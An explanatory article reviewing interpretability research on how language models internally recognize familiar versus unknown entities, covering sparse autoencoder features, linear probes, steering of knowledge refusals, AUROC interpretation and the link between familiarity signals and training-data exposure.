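# What a language model recognizes internally and what it says it recognizes: entity familiarity, refusal and training-data membership

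## What does it mean for a language model to find something familiar?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model's predictions fit a very large collection of documents. Some names occur many thousands of times in such a collection, some once or twice, and some never. Researchers have found that a model's internal computation differs between famous names and obscure or invented ones, and that the difference appears before the model produces the first word of an answer. They call this entity recognition or entity familiarity. An entity is anything with a proper name, such as a player, a city, a film or a song.

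The subject matters in practice because developers would like to know when a model is about to hallucinate, meaning give a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Authors and publishers may also want to find out whether a company trained its model on a particular text.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's model, Claude, answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when the name is changed to "Michael Batkin". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) saw the same behavior in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, a question about "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, drew a refusal. Wilson Brown is a plausible name for a basketball player, so the model can't tell from the spelling that he is unknown. It must be drawing on something retained from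 training.

We mix up four things when we say that the model knows who Jordan is and knows that it has never heard of Brown. It is then easy to take evidence for one of the four as evidence for another.

### Exposure, signal, knowledge and claim

Exposure is how often a name or text occurred in the training data, which usually only the developer could check. The familiarity signal is any quantity inside the model that separates names the model knows from names it does not. Researchers compute it from the activations, the numbers the model produces internally while it processes a text. Usable knowledge is the model's ability to state correct facts about an entity. A verbal claim is a statement in the model's output about whether it knows or has seen something. One form of verbal claim is the knowledge refusal, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks information, not for safety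 reasons.

All four agree for Michael Jordan and nearly agree for Wilson Brown. The string "Wilson Brown" probably occurs in the training data, because people have that name, but a basketball player called Wilson Brown does not. In cases between these extremes, any two of the four can disagree.

A language model may have seen a fact in training and still fail to answer a question about it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. It failed about two thirds of 153 such obscure questions, all with answers that were probably in its training data. Larger models store much more but can't always recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*,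 tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the missing name or date, and they also asked plain questions with no passage. By the passage test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent. For example, a model may complete the statement that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there. To count as recalling a fact, the model had to pass four differently worded questions, two of them in reverse, but the gap is too wide for this strict standard to explain all of it.

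Some of the knowledge a model holds is not "usable." *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model failed to generate a correct answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate when it scored them.

The link between exposure and the signal is also loose. Outsiders cannot count how often a name occurred in training, so they use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) scored 1,200 real Polish names in twelve models. In the largest model of the Polish Bielik family, the internal score rose with page views, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would mean both ranked the names in the same order). In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11, although both models separated real names from invented ones. Either the signal in those two models mostly reflects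 whether a name appeared in training rather than how often, or Polish page views are a poor guide to their training data.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that a model's internal familiarity signal can differ from both what it knows and what it claims to know. The paper put the question "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" to four Bielik models of increasing size, using the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. In every model, a score computed from the activations correctly ordered a random pair of one famous and one invented name about 95% of the time or more. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the others did so for 2, 10 and 19. An athlete counted only if all five sampled answers passed a strict judge; a milder standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Many failed answers identified the right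 person but added invented honors, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Two thirds of the 2,520 sampled answers concerned obscure or invented athletes, but the whole set contained only two refusals and one hedge.

Gemma-4-12B errs in the opposite direction, claiming not to recognize names it almost certainly saw in training. It refused to answer about seven of the 42 famous athletes. A model can also claim not to know something it does know. Ferrando and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 2 while it processed a question about a well-known basketball player, and the model declined to answer even though its stored facts were unchanged.

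These studies define "known" differently, so two papers can both report a familiarity signal but link it to different properties. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute, or know an entity but not the particular facts tested. Brzezinka's labels are based on fame, which is presumed to reflect exposure.

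### Tokens, layers and directions

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that may have 150,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname is split into several. In the two smaller Bielik models, each name in Brzezinka's set of athletes was two to eight tokens long.

Every token enters the model as a vector, a long row of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and its vectors have 2,048 numbers. Each layer does two things at every position. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a perceptron step transforms the vector where it stands and often supplies stored facts. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. After layer 12, for example:

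h₁₂ = h₁₁ + (attention output of layer 12) + (perceptron output of layer 12)

This running vector is the residual stream. In a question about Michael Jordan, the stream at "Jordan" begins as the entry for that one token. Attention then adds the information that "Michael" came before it, and later layers can add what the model has stored about the player. In a question about Wilson Brown, the same steps happen at "Brown", but the model has nothing stored about a player with that name.

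A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it measures some property. Suppose the stream had two numbers instead of 2,048, and "Jordan" ended up at (3, 1) and "Brown" at (0, 1). If the direction (1, 0) represented fame, Jordan would score 3 and Brown 0, and the second number wouldn't affect either score. A common way to find such a direction in a real model is to average the activations for many known names and subtract the average for many unknown names. This method assumes that the model represents the property along a straight line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that assumption as a useful approximation with counterexamples.

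A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for familiarity, a researcher runs the model on a set of names, labels each name as known or unknown, and fits the classifier to the recorded activations. The researcher then judges the probe by how well it classifies names that weren't used in the fitting. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the stream by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction.

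Unlike a probe, which the researcher has to tell what to look for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalizes poor reconstruction of the activation and the use of too many directions. Each dictionary entry is called a feature or, in some papers, a "latent". On the last token of "Michael Jordan", one might expect a feature for basketball to be active, and perhaps one for Chicago. Ferrando and colleagues searched such dictionaries for Gemma 2 and found some features that are active on known names of many kinds and others that are active on unknown names.

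Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs. The researcher replaces the residual stream x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength, and observes the output. When researchers added a direction for known names, Gemma 2 invented an answer about Wilson Brown where it had refused before. At the strengths they chose, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, so they also tried random features at the same strength for comparison.

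### Reading an AUROC

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a familiarity score gives three known names 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invented names 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a known name with an invented one. The known name at 0.9 scores higher than all three invented names, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The known name therefore ranks higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

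The figure measures only order, so a developer cannot use it to decide where to set the threshold between "known" and "unknown", or to predict how many mistakes a given threshold will produce. It also depends on which names are compared, and famous athletes are easy to separate from invented ones. Small samples inflate it further when the researcher is free to choose the best layer afterwards. Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels of 84 names, which removed any real signal, and picked the best layer each time. One shuffle in twenty still reached about 0.70 or more. The reported values of 0.95 are far above that level, but a study of this size could get 0.7 by chance.

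### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways presence and use can differ. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and compare the two.

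Clues that accompany familiarity are easy to find. In the Bielik experiment, the number of tokens in a name, without any information from inside the model, separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the smaller models and 0.61 in the larger ones. The wording of a question can also be a clue, since the model will probably fail a question that mentions a recent year. Kazei therefore counts as evidence only the margin by which a probe beats the best of four classifiers that use only features of the question. For telling upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, the margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. The margin of 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. A probe for whether Qwen's answer would be correct gained about 3 points or less, so most of its apparent success came from the question rather than the model's state.

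Passing that test still leaves open whether the model relies on what the probe picks up. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this for a related property, the truth of a statement. They took a working probe on Gemma 2 9B and used an SAE to break its direction into features. Separately they ranked the same features by how strongly the model's own "True" or "False" depended on them. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top entries. Then they removed features and counted how many answers changed:

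| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13 to 27% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 1% |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output the most, so the probe had relied heavily on features that barely affected the model's answer.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions with those from another image changed the model's answer, although probes found little trace of the count there. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

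Finding out what information a model uses therefore requires an intervention, and the results need careful interpretation. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If adding a direction changes the answer, that direction can influence behavior, but the model may not ordinarily use it to decide. Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream vector, for example, moves the model away from its ordinary operation.

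### A familiar name and a familiar text

Everything so far concerns names, and a model's exposure to a name comes from many documents. Michael Jordan appears in thousands of biographies, box scores and news reports. Removing any one of them from the training data would hardly change the model's familiarity with him.

Recognizing a particular text is a different task from recognizing an entity. A text is a member if it was in the model's training data, and membership inference methods try to determine whether it was. A text may appear in that data only once, but most of its names, facts and stock phrases will also appear elsewhere. Whether a model finds the entities in a text familiar is therefore weak evidence of whether it was trained on that text. An article about Jordan written after training ended would be full of things the model finds familiar, while a private diary that was in the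 training data might not contain any famous names.

Release dates help a little in judging whether a name was in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the point where the training data ends. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often. The researchers allowed that some titles might still overlap with the training data, which could happen because a new song can have an old title.

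The Wikipedia test of Calderon and colleagues comes closer to testing familiarity with a single text, because the model receives the original passage and has to continue it. But the test establishes only that the model has stored the fact. A model that correctly fills in the Boardwalk club may have learned about that gig from the Wikipedia article, a newspaper that told the same story, or a fan page that copied it.

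## Where in the model is the recognition of an entity found?

Ferrando and colleagues provided the definitions, and sometimes the exact features, that later studies of entity recognition often use. They searched for these features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, at the last token of each name. This is the first token at which the model has processed the whole name. Most of their detailed results are for the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

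### Finding the features

The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They also took facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album, and turned each fact into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two completions right, and as unknown if it got none right. They used half of these names to find features, a tenth to adjust settings, and the rest to test the results.

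The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. Each feature in these SAEs has a threshold, and its activation is exactly zero below it, so one can count the names on which a feature fires. The separation score is the share of known names on which it fires minus the share of unknown names:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

A feature that fires on 160 of 200 known players and 20 of 200 unknown ones would score 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A feature that fires on every name or on none scores 0. To find features for unknown names, the researchers subtracted the rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones.

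A high score on players might only mean that the feature responds to basketball stars. The researchers therefore scored every feature on all four types of name, took the lowest of its four scores, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. An example with invented numbers:

| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
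| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Feature A does better on players and films, but the rule selects B because A nearly fails on cities. The researchers also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since such a feature responds to many things besides names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the rule selected a feature in layer 13 for known names and one in layer 15 for unknown names. Changing one word of a title can switch which feature fires. The known-entity feature fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All of these words are common, so the features must depend on the combination of words.

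### Layer 9, or earlier

The best separation scores in Gemma 2 2B rose through the early layers, peaked near layer 9 and then stayed about level. The features that work for all four entity types are mostly in the middle layers, while features in earlier layers are more specialized and less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs and again found the best features in the middle layers.

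Probes can detect a similar signal in earlier layers. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained a linear probe at each layer of Gemma 2 2B to predict whether the model could recall a particular fact. Accuracy leveled off at about 82% around layer 5 and dipped only slightly in the last three layers. In Pythia 12B, accuracy rose more slowly across the layers.

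Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A probe told the two sets apart perfectly from layer 5 onward, but the length of the name's input vector, before the first layer, already gave 83% accuracy. Names like Norlandia look made up, so part of this early signal probably reflects unusual tokens. They also found an attention head in layer 9 that separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), a result that odd spelling explains less well.

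Familiarity is also distinct from identity, meaning which person or place a name refers to. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations group together different mentions of the same entity. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8. Information about identity peaks about a fifth of the way through the model. When a name is made of ordinary words, such as Wilson Brown, the model has to combine the tokens before it can mark the whole name as familiar or unfamiliar, and combining them seems to take several layers.

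Recognition probably doesn't happen in any single layer. Information that an early layer writes to the residual stream can usually still be read in later layers. Single SAE features capture the signal best near layer 9, but a probe can combine all the values in the stream, so it doesn't need one feature that captures the whole signal.

### New songs and predictable words

The test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ends gives some idea of how reliable the two chosen features are. These are the shares of titles on which each feature fired:

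| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in Gemma 2 2B at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature. We therefore can't conclude that the model knows a song just because the unknown-entity feature is inactive.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the predictability of a token does not by itself explain the features. They tested this because famous names are easy to predict (after "12 Angry", the word "Men" is nearly certain), so the features might have tracked predictability rather than stored facts. They ran the models on ordinary web text and compared each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and 0.000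 for the unknown-entity feature.

This is convincing for the unknown-entity feature but less so for the known-entity feature, which fires on only 0.6% of tokens. A feature that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. By a rough calculation, even a correlation of 0.067 implies that the tokens on which the feature fires are, on average, almost a standard deviation more predictable than other tokens. The feature may therefore be partly detecting familiar sequences of words.

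### How a model retrieves a fact about a name

To see what recognition might affect, we need to know how a model gets from a name to a fact. Ferrando and colleagues traced this route in Gemma 2 and found much the same one that earlier researchers had described in other models. For a sentence about which team a player belongs to, it goes roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, attention heads carry information from the first tokens of the name to its last token.
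2. The vector at that last token comes to hold facts about the player. Earlier studies attribute much of this to the perceptron steps in the early layers.
3. In later layers, other attention heads read from that token, pick out facts such as the team, and copy them to the end of the sentence.
4. At the end of the sentence, the model uses what has arrived there to predict the next word.

The method behind this is called activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a sentence about a known player and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same sentence about an unknown player, but replaced one activation with the saved one. If the known player's team is the Lakers and the model would otherwise have answered "Warriors", they measured how far the replacement moved the answer back:

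recovered share = (score of "Lakers" − score of "Warriors", after the replacement) / (the same difference in the saved run)

A value of 1 means this replacement alone fully restored the original preference. The researchers repeated the procedure across positions, layers and attention heads to see which of them carry the fact.

Two of the heads that do the copying in Gemma 2 2B are head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". For the song "Boombastic", they promote words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae".

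These heads attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at an earlier token, to determine how much to read from that token. If the residual stream at the name contains the unknown-entity direction, the key might change so that the head reads less from the name. To test this, the researchers added the direction at the last token of known names, and attention to the name fell. Adding the known-entity direction to unknown names raised it.

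They compared these changes with the effects of ten random SAE features at the same strength. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the chosen feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction:

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
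| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature did hardly better than chance, although the second-best one succeeded in nine of ten comparisons. The evidence that an unknown name reduces retrieval is therefore good for two of the models and mixed for the third. It also does not show how a refusal arises, because a model that retrieves nothing about Wilson Brown could still make something up.

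### Turning refusals on and off

To study refusals, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat versions of the models, because developers train these to decline when they lack information. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the answers containing typical refusal phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Then they added one of the two directions at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

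Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity direction made it refuse nearly every question, whatever the type of entity, while steering with the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. Ten random features served as the comparison. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity direction also raised refusals, but the known-entity direction did not lower them.

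The effect depends heavily on the steering strength, α. The researchers set it between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. One example is a question about where Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to Gemma 2 2B, was born. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At α = 100 it still answered "Germany", and at 200 it began to refuse. At 500 it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and from 700 on most of its answers began with stray characters.

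In another experiment they removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W(new) = W − W dᵀd

where d is the direction, written as a row of length 1. After this change, no layer can write anything along d. If d were (1, 0) in a stream of two numbers, a layer that used to add (3, 1) would now add (0, 1). Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model relies on the direction, because it involves no oversized push. But the random features were a control for the steering only, so we don't know how much removing some other direction would have done.

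Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the same two features in Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that both separate known from unknown names on the 800 held-out test entities, with AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature. Steering at a strength of 400 raised the refusal rate on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. The rate after steering would have been 92% under the original phrase-matching rule, so part of the "nearly every question" result depends on how refusals are counted.

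They then asked what happens at activations that occur naturally. On unedited questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature has a median value of about 5 and never exceeds 32. The published steering pushes it to about 118. On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the feature to a chosen value at the last token of the name only:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Refusals |
|---|---|
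| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
| 118, the value steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value made no difference distinguishable from chance. They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one to the other. Giving a known name the value from an unknown one produced only 12% of the normal difference in refusals, which could also have been chance.

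The known-entity feature did no better in a different test. Che and Li asked Gemma each question twice, once with an entity's common name and once with a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same game. Over 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature did not raise it. The vector at the last token of the name therefore holds the information that improves accuracy, but little of that information is in this single feature.

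A direction computed from average activations, without an SAE, had a larger effect on refusals, but the size of the effect varied by model and intervention. In Gemma, removing the difference between known and unknown names along this direction eliminated 61% of the difference in refusals, while copying it into a known name reproduced 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it eliminated 7% and copying it reproduced 89%. One possible explanation for the low removal figure is that Llama also holds the same information elsewhere, and later layers compensate for its removal.

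This may also explain why removing the direction from all the weights had such a large effect. In a control experiment on a separate refusal direction, Che and Li found that setting it to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. If the unknown-entity direction behaves the same way, the model uses it across many tokens and layers. The steering result alone would show only that steering strongly enough along this direction makes Gemma refuse.

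### Inherited from the base model

Developers first train a base model, which only continues documents, on a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it into a chat model that answers questions and, in the case of Gemma 2, refuses some of them. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, using SAEs that had never processed the chat model's activations. The same directions still affected the chat model's refusals.

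They suggest that the base model already separates familiar from unfamiliar names because this helps it predict text, so fine-tuning only had to connect that existing signal to a new behavior. This is plausible, and Anthropic later described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it is right, adding examples of refusals could teach a model when to act on the signal but couldn't create it, because the signal would come from pretraining.

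The strength of this evidence depends on the steering results. If a direction from the base model changes refusals only at several times its natural strength, the chat model is sensitive to that direction, but the link may play only a small part in ordinary answers. The removal experiment supports the explanation better.

Galeone and colleagues also argue for continuity, citing the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for refusing, which was almost identical before and after fine-tuning (cosines of 0.1197 and 0.1200). But they built both directions from the table that converts the model's final vector into words. The match therefore shows that fine-tuning barely changed this table, and is little evidence of how earlier layers use familiarity.

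### What "known" leaves out

The labels "known" and "unknown" depend on the model's answers to a few questions about each name, and some correct answers will be guesses. For example, a model can often guess a city's country, one of the tested facts, from how the name sounds. Known names are also more famous on average than unknown ones, so the labels can't show whether a feature responds to fame, stored facts, or having seen the name often.

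Dropping the names in between makes the two groups easier to separate than names in general would be. Tamoyan and colleagues built a similar set of 3,669 players, films, cities and songs and labeled each fact separately. Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of these entities, just over half, so they can't be labeled simply as known or unknown. The fact labels also leave out cases in between. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right answer was mostly among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if it was mostly in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary.

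Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B and looked only at questions it tried to answer. They read its activations just before the answer, in the marker that opens the model's turn. This time they compared how strongly each feature fired before correct and incorrect answers:

t = (mean before correct answers − mean before errors) / (standard error of the difference)

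As before, they chose the feature with the highest score on its worst entity type. They had to leave out players because the model refused almost every question about them. The best feature, in layer 13 of 18, predicted errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above guessing but far from reliable.

In ordinary web text, the same feature fires on statements that something is unknown, for example that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". It seems to represent missing information in general. The model may apply this concept to gaps in its own knowledge, or the feature may respond to something about hard questions that resembles missing information.

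The researchers also tested whether the entity features affect the model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked Gemma, "Are you sure you know the movie…? Answer yes or no." It leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to known names made "yes" less likely, and adding the known-entity direction to unknown names made it slightly more likely.

### SAE features and plain probes

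Ferrando and colleagues selected features that work on players, films, cities and songs, so success on those four types is expected. A stricter test is whether the features also work on types of names not used to select them. The researchers give examples of the features firing on companies, landmarks and invented fantasy places, but don't report how often they fire.

Brzezinka fitted a simple probe on famous and invented writers and applied it to cities in all four Bielik models. It ranked famous cities above invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999, as long as the wording of the question stayed the same. This shows that a simple probe fitted on one type of name can work on another, though famous and invented names are an easy contrast.

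Comparisons on other tasks mostly favor plain probes too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers chose whichever of several standard classifiers did best on validation data, then repeated the choice with classifiers built on SAE features added to the candidates. An SAE classifier did best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance on new data. In eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, sometimes because the researchers had altered the names in it, plain logistic regression usually generalized better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this paper and the entity study. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that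 plain probes generalized better when detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

One comparison involving name recognition is less one-sided. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for whether Gemma 2 can answer a question about a short passage. A plain probe reached about 90% accuracy and the best SAE features about 80%. They then applied the same detectors to passages that mention either a celebrity, such as the actor Gerard Butler, or an unknown person, followed by a question about the person's age. The probe did badly, but a few SAE features did well.

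The probe may have learned to check whether a passage contains the answer, which doesn't help when the answer has to come from memory. Other features, at an earlier layer, did separate celebrities from unknown people, but the search on the original task did not select them, so the features that work are hard to find in advance.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines a more general problem, in which concepts appeared separately in a detector's training data but never together. A model may represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so different combinations of concepts can produce the same vector. If those combinations need different labels, no linear probe can label both correctly. SAEs also failed to recover the concepts in the paper's tests, while a method that solves for the best combination separately for each input succeeded. Familiar words in an unfamiliar title,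 such as "Turquoise Submarine", might pose this problem, although the paper does not test names.

A plain probe is the better first choice for detecting unfamiliar names when labeled examples are available. It takes less compute, is usually more accurate, and can use parts of the signal that no single feature captures. The SAE was more useful for exploration. One of its features fires on unknown films as well as unknown cities, which suggests that familiarity is at least partly separate from what a name refers to. The SAE also gave researchers a specific direction to add or remove. Che and Li's results at natural activations suggest that this direction is only one part of a more widely distributed signal.

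## Does the signal measure how often the model met a name in training?

The probes described so far learned from labels such as "known" and "unknown" or "real" and "invented". A famous name differs from an invented one in several ways, and a probe could be using any of them. The famous name occurred more often in the training data. It belongs to something real, so it probably occurred at least once. It may also look more like a name, since an invented one can pair a first name and a surname that rarely go together.

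Adding a third group of names, real but obscure, helps to tell these explanations apart, because they make different predictions:

| If the signal reflects | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented |
|---|---|---|
| How often the name occurred | Large difference | Small difference |
| Whether it occurred at all | Little difference | Large difference |
| How natural it looks | Little difference | Depends on how well the inventor imitated real names |

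### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka's study of the four Bielik models included all three groups and covered cities, writers and musicians as well as athletes. The invented names, like "Roman Lewandowicz", follow Polish word-formation rules. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the question, several tokens after the name, because a rare string can disturb the activations at its own position whether or not the model has learned about the person.

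The study used two kinds of score. One is an ordinary linear probe. The other needs no labels and measures how concentrated the activity is among the neurons of one layer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then its share of the activity and the concentration are

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

Four equally active neurons each have a share of 0.25, and their concentration is 0.25. If only one of them is active, the concentration is 1. Brzezinka expected recall to activate a few neurons strongly and invention to activate many weakly. The published figures count a separation in either direction, so they show that concentration differs between the groups, but not that it always differs in the expected direction. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the shares, a related measure, and reported whichever of the two did better.

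These are the AUROCs for athletes across the four models:

| Contrast | Concentration or entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous vs. invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous vs. obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure vs. invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

Whether a person exists can't explain the second row, because every name in it is real. In the third row, the models have probably seen little or nothing about the obscure athletes, yet something still separates them from the invented ones. It could be a trace of rare exposure or something odd about the invented names. Brzezinka treats 0.70–0.82 as an upper bound on how much the form of a name contributes to the first row. The probe's range in the third row is higher, so by the same reasoning its bound is 0.91, and the form of a name could contribute substantially to its result in the first row.

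### Ten levels of popularity

If the signal measures exposure, it should rise steadily from obscure names to famous ones. Brzezinka's follow-up study tested this on a larger set of names. For each of the same four domains, Brzezinka collected 300 real Polish people or places with an article in the Polish Wikipedia, sorted them by page views over twelve months, and split them into ten groups of 30. Brzezinka also added 60 invented names per domain, for a total of 1,200 real and 240 invented names. The invented names had about as many tokens as the real ones, so token count alone separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52.

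Twelve chat models from four families took the test. The developers of Bielik trained it with a focus on Polish. Those of PLLuM took existing models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral-NeMo, and continued their training on Polish text. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special focus on Polish. For each model, a probe learned to tell names in the three most popular groups from invented ones. Brzezinka then checked whether its score rose with page views among the real names. The largest model of each family did as follows:

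| Model | Real vs. invented (AUROC) | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 |

All four models separate real names from invented ones about equally well, but only the two with extra Polish training show a clear gradient. Across all twelve models, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 for Bielik and PLLuM and never above 0.11 for the others. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation rises only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion. With the measures of concentration, the average gap between the two groups shrinks from 0.32 to 0.18, and PLLuM 4B shows no gradient.

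Using popular names as the probe's training examples of "real" names creates some bias toward a positive result. That bias can't explain the difference between families, because all of them had the same treatment. The twelve models are also weaker evidence than twelve independent models would be, because they come from four families, and models in one family share most of their training data.

Gemma-4's activations do hold information about fame, despite its low figure. In the first study, a probe trained to tell famous names from obscure ones reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma-4 12B. The follow-up probe learned to separate real names from invented ones instead, and the direction that does this best in Gemma-4 may have little to do with popularity. The names also differed. The first study chose its famous names for their fame, and names that famous are rare among everyone with a Wikipedia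 article. In a pilot, Brzezinka scored the first study's 336 real names and found an average correlation with page views of 0.75, higher than any model reached on the new set.

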